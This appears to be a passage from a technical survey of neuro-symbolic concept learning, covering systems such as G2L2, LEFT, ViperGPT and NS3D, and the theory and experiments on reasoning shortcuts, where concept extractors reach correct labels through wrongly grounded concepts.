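FALCON's parser needs the information that "red" is a new object property, whereas a system called G2L2 learns this from how people use the word. In *Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022) gave G2L2 a few general grammar rules and the operations for CLEVR, but no list of concepts. G2L2 learns a two-part entry for every word. The entry for "shiny" contains a syntactic type, which specifies that the word combines with a description of objects on its right, and a small program, *filter*(*x*, SHINY). SHINY is a vector that the system creates for this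 word and trains along with the rest.

At the start, G2L2 lists every program that the operations allow, up to a certain size, as a possible meaning of every word. Each candidate has a weight *τ*, and training raises the weights of candidates that lead to right answers. Trying all combinations would be hopeless. In a set of navigation commands that Mao and colleagues also used, each word has 178 candidates, which makes about 10¹¹ combinations for a sentence of five words. G2L2 avoids most of this work by running parts of a sentence early. If two readings of "the green object" both return a list of object scores, $v_1$ and $v_2$, it replaces them with a weighted average:

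$$v' = \frac{e^{\tau_1} v_1 + e^{\tau_2} v_2}{e^{\tau_1} + e^{\tau_2}}$$

With weights of 2 and 0, the first reading counts for 88% of the result. The rest of the sentence then needs only one list.

On ordinary CLEVR questions, G2L2 scored 98.3% and NS-CL 98.9%. Mao and colleagues also trained both systems with 90% of the counting questions removed, keeping only short ones such as "How many red objects are there?" On the full range of counting questions, G2L2 then scored 96.8% and NS-CL 18.9%. Both systems use the same kind of executor, and NS-CL did well in similar tests with "purple" and "right of", so its low score probably came from its neural parser turning unfamiliar questions into readable but wrong programs.

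In successful training runs, G2L2 also translated all the navigation commands correctly, including commands for up to 48 actions after training on commands for at most 22. Out of 100 runs, 74 reached perfect accuracy on the training data, and the other 26 averaged 94%. Mao and colleagues could read the learned entries to see what had gone wrong. The errors were usually in the entries for "and" and "after", which sometimes allowed "jump and run twice" to mean that both actions should be repeated. They had also excluded pronoun-like references and words with several meanings from the CLEVR questions, though both are common in ordinary language.

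Some of the same researchers have since turned to real video, but without programs. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on about 351,000 triples, each with a frame from before an action, a sentence describing the action and a frame from after it. They also built a larger dataset from photographs, using an image generator to make the "after" pictures. The network learned to predict the sentence from the two pictures and, in some versions, to predict one picture from the other and the sentence.

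Predicting pictures helped the network learn verbs more than it helped with nouns. It helped most with verbs that name a result, such as "open" and "fill", and less with those that describe the manner of a movement. In the generated dataset, the average surprisal of the right verb in new verb–object combinations fell from 8.53 to 8.05 bits. This is a modest gain, raising the verb's typical probability from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 265. The before-and-after pairs resemble the conditions and effects in a neuro-symbolic action concept. However, the network has no separate symbol for "open" that an executor could use, so success at this task would not give people a trace to read.

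### Predicates invented from scenes

A system can also form a concept that nobody has named. Logicians call a true-or-false statement about objects a predicate, and "predicate invention" means building new predicates that make a rule shorter or more accurate. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) presents NeSy-π, which learns from scenes that do or do not fit a hidden pattern. People give it six predicates, which describe an object's presence, shape and colour, the distance and direction between two objects, and the slope of a row.

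NeSy-π starts with a very general rule and adds conditions step by step. It then joins several promising rules with "or" to make a new predicate. For example, it can join "both objects are blue" and "both objects are red" into a predicate that means "same colour" in a world with only those two colours. Ten rules allow 1,013 combinations, so the system scores each one and keeps the best. The score is the degree to which a predicate holds in the positive scenes multiplied by the degree to which it fails in the negative ones, and a perfect predicate gets 1.

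The invented predicates raised the score from 0.34 to 0.92 on scenes in which three objects had the same colour and shape. The average rose from 0.855 to 0.911 on objects arranged as letters of the alphabet, and the time per letter fell from 126 to 65 minutes. All the scenes came from a game engine, and the object detector had been trained on labelled scenes of the same kind.

Reading the invented predicates reveals faults that don't show in the scores. For the pattern "close", NeSy-π produced a predicate called "inv_pred253", which holds if two objects are between 15% and 40% of the table's width apart, so two objects that almost touch would not count as close. Objects in the scenes were at most a seventh of the table apart, or about 14%, which suggests that the two figures were measured differently. A predicate for check marks accepts directions from 162° to 180° and from 198° to 216° but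 leaves out the 18° in between. Both predicates fit the examples well but have limits that no person would choose. A reader can at least see these limits, which is impossible with a vector.

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) goes further and invents predicates from images without a given list of colours and shapes. A language model then replaces the predicates' placeholder names with words, such as "same shape and different colour". The test images were still simple coloured shapes. *EXPIL* (2024) applied predicate invention to three game-like environments and outperformed neural and neuro-symbolic baselines. Roboticists also invent predicates for planning. In *From Real World to Logic and Back* (2025), Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava have robots derive them from unannotated demonstrations. But invented predicates aren't always readable. According to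 *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), the designers of one planning system admit that its predicates' physical meaning is hard to interpret because the predicates are neural networks.

### Language models that write the program

By 2023, large language models could write usable code, so they could replace the trained parser. In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) gave the code-writing model Codex descriptions of functions such as *find*, *exists* and *compute_depth*, with a few examples. Each function calls an existing vision or language model. Asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, Codex wrote a short Python program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. With eight muffins and two children, the answer is 4.

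ViperGPT needs no training of its own, and its vocabulary is open because a concept is just a phrase, such as "muffin", that the program passes to a detector. On RefCOCO, where the task is to find the object in a photograph that a phrase describes, ViperGPT reached 72.0%, compared with 55.0% for GLIP, the detector that *find* uses. A network trained for the task reached 94.0%. On GQA's questions about photographs, ViperGPT got 48.1% right. BLIP-2, the model that it calls for simple questions, got 44.7% by itself, and the best of the trained systems in the comparison got 72.1%. Surís and colleagues write that the approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". The Python code does compute the answer, but that doesn't ensure that the regions returned for "muffin" contain muffins.

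LEFT, introduced in *What's Left?* (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2023), combines a language model with concepts that the system learns itself. GPT-3.5 translates each question into first-order logic, a formal language with expressions such as "there is an *x*" and "for all *x*". For "the blue sphere", it writes a formula that picks out the *x* for which blue(*x*) and sphere(*x*) are true. The logical operations and a few functions, such as *count* and *describe*, are fixed, but the language model makes up the concept names and specifies how many objects each one takes. LEFT then creates a small neural network for each name and trains it from the answers, using soft rules for "and", "or" and "count" similar to those of NS-CL.

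LEFT scored 99.6% on CLEVR with all the training data. With a tenth of the data, it scored 94.1% and NS-CL scored 98.9%. Hsu and colleagues explain the gap by NS-CL's built-in knowledge that there are four attributes, that every concept belongs to one, and that concepts of the same attribute exclude each other. Without this knowledge, LEFT can be applied more widely but needs more examples.

An open list of names also allows synonyms. If the language model writes "front" for one question and "in-front-of" for another, LEFT trains two unrelated networks for the same relation. On questions written by people, LEFT got 69.8% right, while MDETR, a network without programs, got 81.7%. Hsu and colleagues suspect that synonyms contributed to LEFT's weaker result. For about one question in nine, the language model wrote a program that could not run. LEFT can detect such syntax errors and ask for another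 program, but it can't recover from a program that runs but has the wrong meaning.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether the concepts learned from CLEVR questions could solve three new kinds of task without further training: finding an object from a description, solving a puzzle with several unknown objects, and completing a pattern in a grid. LEFT solved 94%, 75% and 87% of these, respectively. When correct programs replaced those from GPT-3.5, it solved 100%, 92% and 100%, so most of the errors came from translation and few from the concepts. ViperGPT solved 8%, 34% and 4%. Its detectors had not been trained on CLEVR and many of its programs did not run, so this comparison tests 2023 components on unfamiliar pictures more than it tests the two designs.

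### Events in video

Verbs such as "collide" need more than one image. *CLEVRER* (2019) is a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, with questions about what happened, why, what will happen next, and what would have happened without a certain object. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) extended NS-CL to these videos.

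Their system detects the objects in every frame and links them into tracks. It compares an object's track with a vector for "moving" to decide whether the object moves, and it identifies collisions similarly, using features of pairs of objects. Another network learns to predict how the objects will move and look. To answer "What would happen without the red block?", the system removes the block from this network's input, predicts what would happen, and pastes the objects into artificial frames. It then applies the same concept vectors to those frames.

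The system needed no labels for colours or collisions, but it did use annotated programs for the questions. It answered 90.7% of the descriptive questions correctly. The other questions each have several options, and a question counts as correct only if the system judges every option correctly. On these it scored 82.8% for explanations, 82.0% for predictions and 46.5% for counterfactuals, where the best competitor without attribute labels scored 14.7%. The vectors for "red" and "collide" are the same for every type of question, so the drop from 82.8% to 46.5% is probably due mostly to errors in the predicted motion. Planning with such concepts therefore requires accurate predictions as well as correct detectors for effects.

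### Three-dimensional scenes and human motion

In a room, even "left" may depend on a third thing. "Facing the chair, the lamp on its right" involves a lamp, a chair and a viewpoint, and "the monitor in the middle of the other two" involves three monitors. *NS3D* (2023) added an operation for such relations to the NS-CL design. The value for object *i* is:

$$y_i = \min\Big(x_i,\ \sum_j \sum_k r_j \, s_k \, p_{ijk}\Big)$$

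Here $x_i$ is the degree to which the object fits the description so far. The numbers $r_j$ and $s_k$ are the probabilities that objects *j* and *k* are the two reference objects, and $p_{ijk}$ is the learned probability that the relation holds for all three. This is the *Relate* operation of NS-CL with one more sum. The amount of computation grows quickly, since a room with 50 objects requires a table of 125,000 probabilities, compared with 2,500 for a relation between two objects.

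The rooms are scans of real interiors, with the objects already separated. In the comparison by Hsu and colleagues, NS3D trained on all the data found the right object for 62.7% of computer-generated descriptions. The best of three networks without programs found it for 67.0%, although that network chose among fewer object categories. With 0.5% of the training data, NS3D found the right object for 42.6% of descriptions, and the three networks for between 8% and 17%. Explicit concepts therefore gave a large advantage when training data were scarce, but none when all the data were used.

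For human motion, the input is a sequence of joint positions, and a typical question is what a person does after kicking and before moving backward. No ready-made detector can cut such a sequence into separate actions, so NSPose, a system Mao and colleagues describe, learns when an action takes place together with what it is.

Hsu and colleagues used the same executor and the same kind of prompt for LEFT in all these domains. The table compares LEFT's results with those of the specialised systems. The robot figures are average rewards, and the others are accuracies.

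| Task | LEFT | Specialised neuro-symbolic system | Network without programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, generated questions | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| CLEVR, questions by people | 69.8% | 67.8% | 81.7% |
| 3D rooms, generated descriptions | 62.0% | 62.7% | 67.0% |
| 3D rooms, descriptions by people | 48.5% | 52.6% | 43.0% |
| Human motion | 58.2% | 57.8% | 43.0% |
| Packing objects with a robot | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.708 |

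LEFT roughly matched systems whose designers had written a separate language for each domain, except on people's descriptions of rooms, where NS3D benefited from hand-written examples for that domain. First-order logic therefore seems general enough to replace several specialised languages. The accuracies of 48% to 62% outside CLEVR are much too low for anyone to trust a single concept value without checking it.

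### Mazes and other scene-level concepts

A maze can consist of hedges, drawn lines or coffee beans, so no detector for a material or shape will find all mazes. *What Makes a Maze Look Like a Maze?* (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Deep Schema Grounding, a method that describes such a concept by its parts and the order in which to identify them. A language model writes this description, called a schema, from the concept's name alone. For "maze", the parts are the layout, the walls, and the entry and exit, which depend on the layout. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then looks for each part and might identify the walls as coffee beans. These findings go into the same model's prompt when it answers a question about the picture. The method involves no training.

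They tested it on 180 real photographs of 12 concepts, including "treasure map", "atom" and "deceiving", with three questions each. GPT-4o answered 66.4% correctly without a schema, 68.1% with only the schema added to the prompt, and 70.1% when the parts were found in the right order. Showing the model the whole conversation in which it had identified the parts added another 2.9 points, bringing the full method to 73.0%. An individual person agreed with the majority of human annotators 84.6% of the time. When the model had to answer in its own words, the full method's gain shrank to about one point, and answers to two-way questions got worse. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures don't show what current ones can do.

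The method puts "walls: coffee beans" in the prompt of a neural network, which may or may not use it. Unlike NS-CL, it has no executor that computes the answer from the concept values, so if a person corrected the entry, no fixed rule would determine how the answer changed.

A schema for a maze can include "an unobstructed path from entry to exit". This path is the most important part of a maze and the hardest to check, and Hsu and colleagues found that vision-language models struggle with such spatial conditions. An executor with a program for tracing paths could in principle test this condition if it had a reliable map of the walls.

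### What is still fixed

In their 2025 article, Mao and colleagues name the predefined operations as a main limitation. Replacing them with ordinary Python, as in ViperGPT, permits loops and recursion but makes learning from answers harder. A correction must pass backwards through every step of the program, and over a long loop it may shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The number of possible results can also become too large to track. This helps explain why, in 2023, ViperGPT had a full programming language but trained no concepts, while LEFT trained its concepts with a small set of logical operations.

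Curricula are still used, but they have become simpler. G2L2 needs only to see short sentences before long ones, whereas NS-CL's designers sorted questions by the structure of each question's program. Mao and colleagues consider it an open problem how a system could choose its own sequence of lessons and adapt it as it learns, as people do.

Most of these systems can add a concept more easily than they can revise one. FALCON places a new concept's box relative to existing boxes, which are by then fixed. If the box for "vireo" is slightly wrong, the error carries over to the box for "white-eyed vireo", and later correcting the "vireo" box doesn't automatically correct the other. Šír, in a review of a system that repairs faulty logical theories by inserting neural concepts, traces work on revising symbolic rules back to an early system called KBANN. But someone revising a rule can edit one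 condition at a time, while changing a concept's vector affects every question that uses the concept, including those the system already answered correctly.

Researchers have mostly built separate systems for images, rooms, motion and robots, with little shared knowledge. LEFT shares the executor and the word "left" across domains, but it trains a new network for "left" in each. Mao and colleagues suggest a common library, in which "close to" would use the same notion of distance in every domain. Until such a library exists, showing that "left" is correct in pictures is only weak evidence about "left" in a system that moves a robot's arm.

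## Whether a learned concept means what its name says

Mao and colleagues could check what NS-CL's concepts pick out because CLEVR comes with a true description of every scene. A hospital or car maker usually has only inputs, the right decisions, and perhaps some rules that connect the two. Several systems learn concepts from these alone, and they are the clearest examples of how a concept can acquire the wrong meaning without anyone noticing.

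### Learning concepts through given rules

In these systems, a concept extractor, usually a neural network, assigns probabilities to the concepts in an input, and fixed rules that people write in advance determine which label follows from them. The training examples contain the label but not the concepts, because annotating concepts is expensive.

The standard test task is adding two handwritten digits. Each example consists of two images from MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, and their sum. The extractor has to learn to recognise the ten digits without labels for the individual images.

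DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines a neural network with a programming language for probabilistic logic. It calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept assignments that fit it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\ \text{consistent with}\ y} p(c \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the label, and *c* is one complete assignment of values to the concepts. In the addition task, *c* is a pair of digits, and it is consistent with *y* if the digits add up to *y*. Suppose the extractor gives these invented probabilities for two images whose sum is 8:

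| | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only two pairs with a probability above zero add up to 8. The pair (3, 5) has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and (5, 3) has 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the label 8 has probability 0.48. Training adjusts the extractor to raise this probability. A small increase in the first image's probability for 3 raises it by 0.6 times that increase, while a small increase for 5 raises it by only 0.3 times the increase. Training therefore favours (3, 5), but only because the extractor already did. If the extractor had initially favoured (5, 3), the same label would have pushed it further towards (5, 3).

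The sum can get very long, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million possible assignments. DeepProbLog avoids listing them one by one by compiling the rules into a compact circuit that computes the same result.

The Semantic Loss uses the negative logarithm of this sum as a penalty during training. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.48, or about 0.73, and it drops to 0 if the extractor puts all its probability on pairs that fit the label. Like some other designs in the first section, the Semantic Loss doesn't use the rules after training, so new predictions may break them.

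Logic Tensor Networks replace "true" and "false" with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and logical connectives with arithmetic. For example, "*A* or *B*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. If "red light" has the value 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, then "red light or pedestrian" has the value 0.92. Training raises the degree to which the concepts and the right label satisfy the rules. For a new input, the system picks the most probable concepts and then the label that fits them best.

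Abductive learning works backwards from the label. If the extractor outputs 3 and 6 for two images whose sum is 8, the system finds the closest pair that adds up to 8 and trains the extractor as if someone had annotated the images with that pair. But (3, 5) and (2, 6) each differ from (3, 6) in one digit, so the system may well choose the wrong one.

DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, abductive learning and the Semantic Loss behave differently while the concept extractor is uncertain. Once it is certain, the first three all infer the same label from its concepts, and the Semantic Loss penalises any concept assignment that conflicts with the right label. None of the four can penalise a wrong assignment that is consistent with the right label.

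### Right labels from wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding that still yields correct labels and obeys the given rules. In their overview of the subject, Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with an addition task that has only two training examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. An extractor that recognises all four digits gets both sums right. So does one that classifies every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

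Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 ways to classify the four digits that match the labelled sums. Only one of them identifies every digit correctly. In this case, more data would help. If the training set also contained two 5s with the label 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the label 8, the model would have to classify 5 and 3 correctly to match the labels, and therefore 4 and 2 as well.

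More data doesn't always help. In the driving example from the first section, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The table shows the concepts that two faulty extractors would output for every combination of pedestrian and red light.

| On the road | Right action | Extractor that swaps the concepts | Extractor that outputs "red light" for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | neither |
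| Red light only | stop | pedestrian | red light |
| Pedestrian only | stop | red light | red light |
| Both | stop | both | red light |

Both extractors lead to the right action in every row. A million more dashcam images labelled "stop" or "go" would not reveal the fault, because the rule treats the two concepts the same way.

Reasoning shortcuts differ from the better-known shortcuts in machine learning, where a classifier relies on a watermark or background that happens to accompany the right answer. Those shortcuts usually come from biased data. NS-VQA's visual network made a similar mistake when it classified shapes by their colour, and unbiased images corrected it. A reasoning shortcut can arise from the rules alone, even if the rules are correct and the data are complete and free of errors.

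A network may use a symbol for something other than what its name says. This is easy to overlook, because in ordinary programming a symbol means whatever the programmer uses it for. Someone writing a program to add two digits would name one set of symbols for the left digit and another for the right. As Marconato and colleagues point out, a network that processes both images together might use the "left" symbols for the right digit and vice versa, and still get the same sum.

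### Counting the shortcuts

How many shortcuts a task allows can be calculated before anyone trains a system. Let *g* be the true concept values of an input and *β*(*g*) the label that the rules assign to them. A map *α* describes how an extractor translates true values into learned ones, so a perfect extractor has *α*(*g*) = *g*. The counting theorem in Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, leads to this number of shortcuts:

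$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\} - 1$$

The sum runs over all maps that the extractor could learn. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 excludes the correct map from the count. The theorem assumes that each input has exactly one correct set of concept values and each set of values has exactly one label. The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts, which always map the same true values to the same learned values.

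A small example is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The four possible inputs are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A map can send each of them to any of the four, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 maps. To preserve every label, a map must send (0,0) and (1,1) each to one of those two inputs, and likewise for (0,1) and (1,0). This leaves two choices for each input, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps preserve every label, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

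The number of shortcuts drops if both bits pass through the same function. Only four functions map one bit to one bit: leave it alone, flip it, always output 0, and always output 1. The two constant functions always make the bits equal, so they give the wrong label when the original bits differ. The only remaining shortcut is to flip both bits, which doesn't change whether they differ.

With three bits, the label is 1 if the number of ones is odd. If the extractor processes the bits together, 65,536 maps preserve the label. If all three bits pass through one function, only the correct map preserves it, because flipping all three turns an odd number of ones into an even number. A small change in the task can therefore determine whether any shortcut exists.

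For an unrestricted extractor and training data that contain every combination of concept values, the count has a simple form. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, show that the number of label-preserving maps is

$$\prod_{y} n_y^{\,n_y}$$

where $n_y$ is the number of concept assignments that lead to label *y*. In a version of the driving task with three concepts, "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", the car may go only if the light is green and neither of the other two is present. One of the eight assignments leads to "go" and seven lead to "stop". The formula gives 1 × 7⁷, or 823,543 maps, of which one is correct.

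For the sum of two digits, the same formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps. For BDD-OIA, a real driving dataset with 21 concepts, it gives a number with more than 900 digits. In the digit task, every shortcut disappears if a single function classifies each image separately and all pairs of digits occur, because two equal digits *c* must add up to 2*c*, which fixes the value of *c*.

These numbers count possible solutions, and training may never find most of them. A neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar images, so it is unlikely to learn a map that treats every combination of concepts arbitrarily. The count is most useful when it is zero. If it is large, one still has to train the system and check which solution it learned.

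### When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

Concepts are identifiable, in the statistical sense, if any system that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the true concepts. With an unrestricted extractor, they are not identifiable whenever the rules assign the same label to different concept assignments. Swapping two assignments that share a label in the correct extractor's output gives another extractor that fits equally well, so even infinite data would not be enough to distinguish them. Marconato, Teso and Passerini conclude that labels alone can recover the concepts only if each label follows from exactly one assignment, which they note is seldom the case.

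Labels can rarely distinguish every concept assignment, because there are usually far fewer labels than assignments. The simplified driving task, for example, has eight assignments but only two labels, which can distinguish at most two of them.

An extractor could also spread its probability over several concept assignments, including wrong ones. Given an image of a pedestrian, for instance, it might give 50% to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only", which both lead to "stop". So one has to rule out such mixtures, as well as deterministic shortcuts, before concluding that the concepts are right.

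The overview by Marconato and colleagues calls the condition under which this works extremality. A mixture of two assignments with different labels must never make the system as certain of a label as a single assignment would. For example, the digits (0, 1) sum to 1 and (0, 2) to 2. If the extractor gives each pair a probability of 50%, DeepProbLog gives each sum 50%, compared with 100% for either pair alone. A wrong mixture of this kind therefore lowers the system's accuracy, and training can correct it. The condition holds for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, and for Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operations.

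If extremality holds and there are no deterministic shortcuts, any system that fits the labels perfectly has learned the true concepts. This result also relies on the assumptions of the counting theorem and on the concepts capturing everything in the input that matters for the label. The last assumption is easy to violate in practice. If drivers in the training videos also stopped for ambulances but the rules have no concept for them, another concept may end up covering ambulances too.

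#### Imperfect labels and limited data

No real system fits its labels perfectly. Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that small errors in predicting the labels guarantee small errors in the concepts if two conditions hold. The same function must classify each part of the input separately, and when all the parts have the same value, the rules must give a different label for each value. Addition meets the second condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums, but XOR of two bits doesn't, because (0,0) and (1,1) both have the label 0.

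For an input with *k* parts, their bound has the form

$$\text{concept error} \le C \cdot (\text{label error})^{1/k}$$

where *C* is a constant. One can see roughly why for two digits. Suppose the extractor misclassifies a 4 as a 7 with probability *δ*. When two independent 4s appear together, it makes the same mistake on both with probability *δ*², and the sum is then 14 and not 8. A label error of around *δ*² therefore limits *δ* to about the square root of the label error. Apart from the constant, a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of 10%.

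The number of training examples required also grows quickly with *k*. For two digits, it is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the acceptable concept error, so halving *ε* takes about four times as many examples. For four digits, halving *ε* takes about sixteen times as many.

This is the most encouraging result in the theory, but it depends on the repeated pairs occurring in the data. The task with two examples also uses addition and classifies each digit with the same function, but it has 59 shortcuts because no digit appears next to itself. The result also requires the input to divide into parts that share one set of concepts, which is true of two digit images but not of a street scene with a traffic light and a pedestrian.

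#### Learned rules

Some systems, including many concept bottleneck models, learn their rules along with their concepts. Such a system could output "green light" whenever it sees a pedestrian and learn to stop for green lights. Marconato and colleagues call these combinations joint reasoning shortcuts and report that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Some are harmless because swapping the names afterwards gives the right concepts and rules. Renaming can't repair others, which merge several true concepts into one or combine the concepts with a rule that fails on new combinations. Even when people annotate the concepts, the learned rule may be wrong.

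### How often trained systems learn shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on several tasks and compared the learned concepts with the true ones. On XOR of three bits and on digit addition, the training data contained every combination of concept values. They repeated the training with different random starting points until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each type. When the extractor processed all bits or digits together, every XOR model learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models did. When one function processed each bit or digit separately, no model learned a shortcut on either task, as the counts predict.

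They then kept the separate processing but left some combinations out of the training data. In one task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair were both even or both odd. In another, the system had to predict the sum or product of two digits, and the only training pairs were 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Each cell gives the label score first, then the concept score.

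| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums of three pairs | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products of three pairs | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |

A concept score near zero means that the systems misclassified almost every digit. Random guessing would be right a tenth of the time, but the systems can do worse than that because wrong digits can still add up to the correct sum. In the first task, the even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. All four sums come out right if the extractor classifies 0 as 2, both 2 and 6 as 4, and both 4 and 8 as 6. A similar solution exists for the odd digits with the same three values. In their best runs, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks learned groundings that use only three of the ten digits.

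The sums of three pairs allow only one shortcut besides the correct solution. It classifies 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1, and 3 as 4. All three systems still got a concept score of 0.0 over ten runs, so having few possible shortcuts doesn't mean that systems will rarely learn them. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also had trouble with the labels here, so they didn't find a perfect version of either solution.

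The multiplication examples show that a decent average score can hide one useless concept. The digit 2 appears only in 0 × 2 = 0, where the product is correct whatever value the model gives the 2. The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks had concept scores above 75 but never classified a 2 correctly.

#### Real driving scenes

BDD-OIA is a dataset of frames from driving videos, with about 16,000 for training. People labelled each frame with the permitted actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and with 21 concepts such as "green light", "road clear" and "obstacle on the left". Marconato and colleagues gave DeepProbLog traffic rules linking the concepts to the actions, and used image features from an existing object detector.

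| Training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, labels and concept annotations | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Bottleneck model with additional unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The system's concept score was 39.4 when it learned through labels and 60.5 when it trained on concept annotations (second row). About 21 points of the shortfall therefore came from learning through labels, not from the concepts being hard to see. The rest has other causes, including poor annotations of the concepts for left turns.

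The system with the worst concepts in this table also has the best label score. A developer who chose the system that best predicts the right action would therefore get the least reliable explanations. Marconato and colleagues likewise tuned the systems' settings for label performance in the experiments on digits, as is common in this field.

Trained without concept annotations, DeepProbLog mapped all the true concept assignments for some actions to a single learned one. In effect, it used one assignment that leads to "stop" for every reason to stop.

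#### Later evidence

The theory doesn't depend on network size. A more powerful extractor can represent more maps, including more wrong ones, so scale alone doesn't remove the ambiguity in the rules. However, these are small networks from 2023, and larger ones may have learned better visual features beforehand.

In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, the first standard collection of tasks for measuring reasoning shortcuts. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues cite this work and several other studies as evidence that shortcuts arise naturally under standard training, including in driving tasks, but they also say that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. There are still no benchmarks for very demanding settings, and nobody has evaluated shortcuts on large real-world datasets such as ROAD-R, a collection of driving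 scenes. So there is good evidence that shortcuts are common in tasks with ambiguous rules, but no estimate of how many deployed systems have them.

Rules can also make a system learn some concepts better than others even when there is no shortcut. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits. If all digits are equally frequent, the label is 9 for 19% of pairs and 0 for only 1%, so the system gets far more information about nines than about zeros. If the labels are equally frequent instead, zero becomes the easiest digit to learn, because the label 0 can only mean two zeros. A 2025 analysis of such imbalances by Tsamoura and colleagues implies that the accuracy of each concept should be checked separately.

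### What a shortcut damages

By definition, a reasoning shortcut doesn't reduce label accuracy on data like the training data. DeepProbLog's labels also still formally follow the rules, because it assigns zero probability to any label that conflicts with its concepts. If a factory only needs a machine to sort parts correctly and will never reuse the concepts, a shortcut may be harmless.

A mismatch between a concept and its name most directly harms the system's explanations. For example, a self-driving car might stop for a pedestrian but report a red light. Users can't detect the error from the concept's probability, because these systems tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts.

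Mislearned concepts become dangerous when someone reuses them with different rules. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Its developers reuse the concept extractor from an ordinary car, which has an excellent record of stopping when it should. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the extractor outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, so the emergency rule lets the ambulance drive on.

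Every part of this ambulance works as its tests would suggest. The new rule is sensible, the program applies it correctly, and the extractor never caused a wrong decision in the car. The extractor's fault was already present in the car, but it had no consequences until the two concepts required different actions.

Further training can spread the error to new concepts. If the car later has to learn the concept "stop sign", with a rule that it must stop for one, the extractor may treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

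A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Umili and colleagues (2024) studied tasks such as reaching a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The system can swap the labels "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing any reward. They found extremely many such shortcuts in commonly used kinds of task. The swaps did not harm learning on a single task, because the system still told the relevant objects apart, but they can harm transfer to a task that requires only the gem.

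Formal verification also depends on grounding. An engineer may want to prove that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The proof needs a mathematical definition of "pedestrian", which neuro-symbolic verification takes from a trained concept extractor. If the extractor has learned a shortcut, the proof can be valid without showing that the car stops for pedestrians. Such a proof may be worse than none if it leads people to stop testing.

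### Does this apply to the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner?

The theory was developed for systems with a fixed set of rules, but NS-CL runs a different program for each question. Applying the theory to NS-CL is therefore an inference, though parts of it carry over fairly directly.

Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks with shared concepts is equivalent to training on one task that combines all their rules. A shortcut survives only if it gives the right label in every task. In this respect, NS-CL's questions are like many small tasks. Suppose a scene contains two red cubes and a blue sphere, and the system has swapped "red" and "blue". It would still answer "Is there a red thing?" correctly but get "How many red things are there?" wrong.

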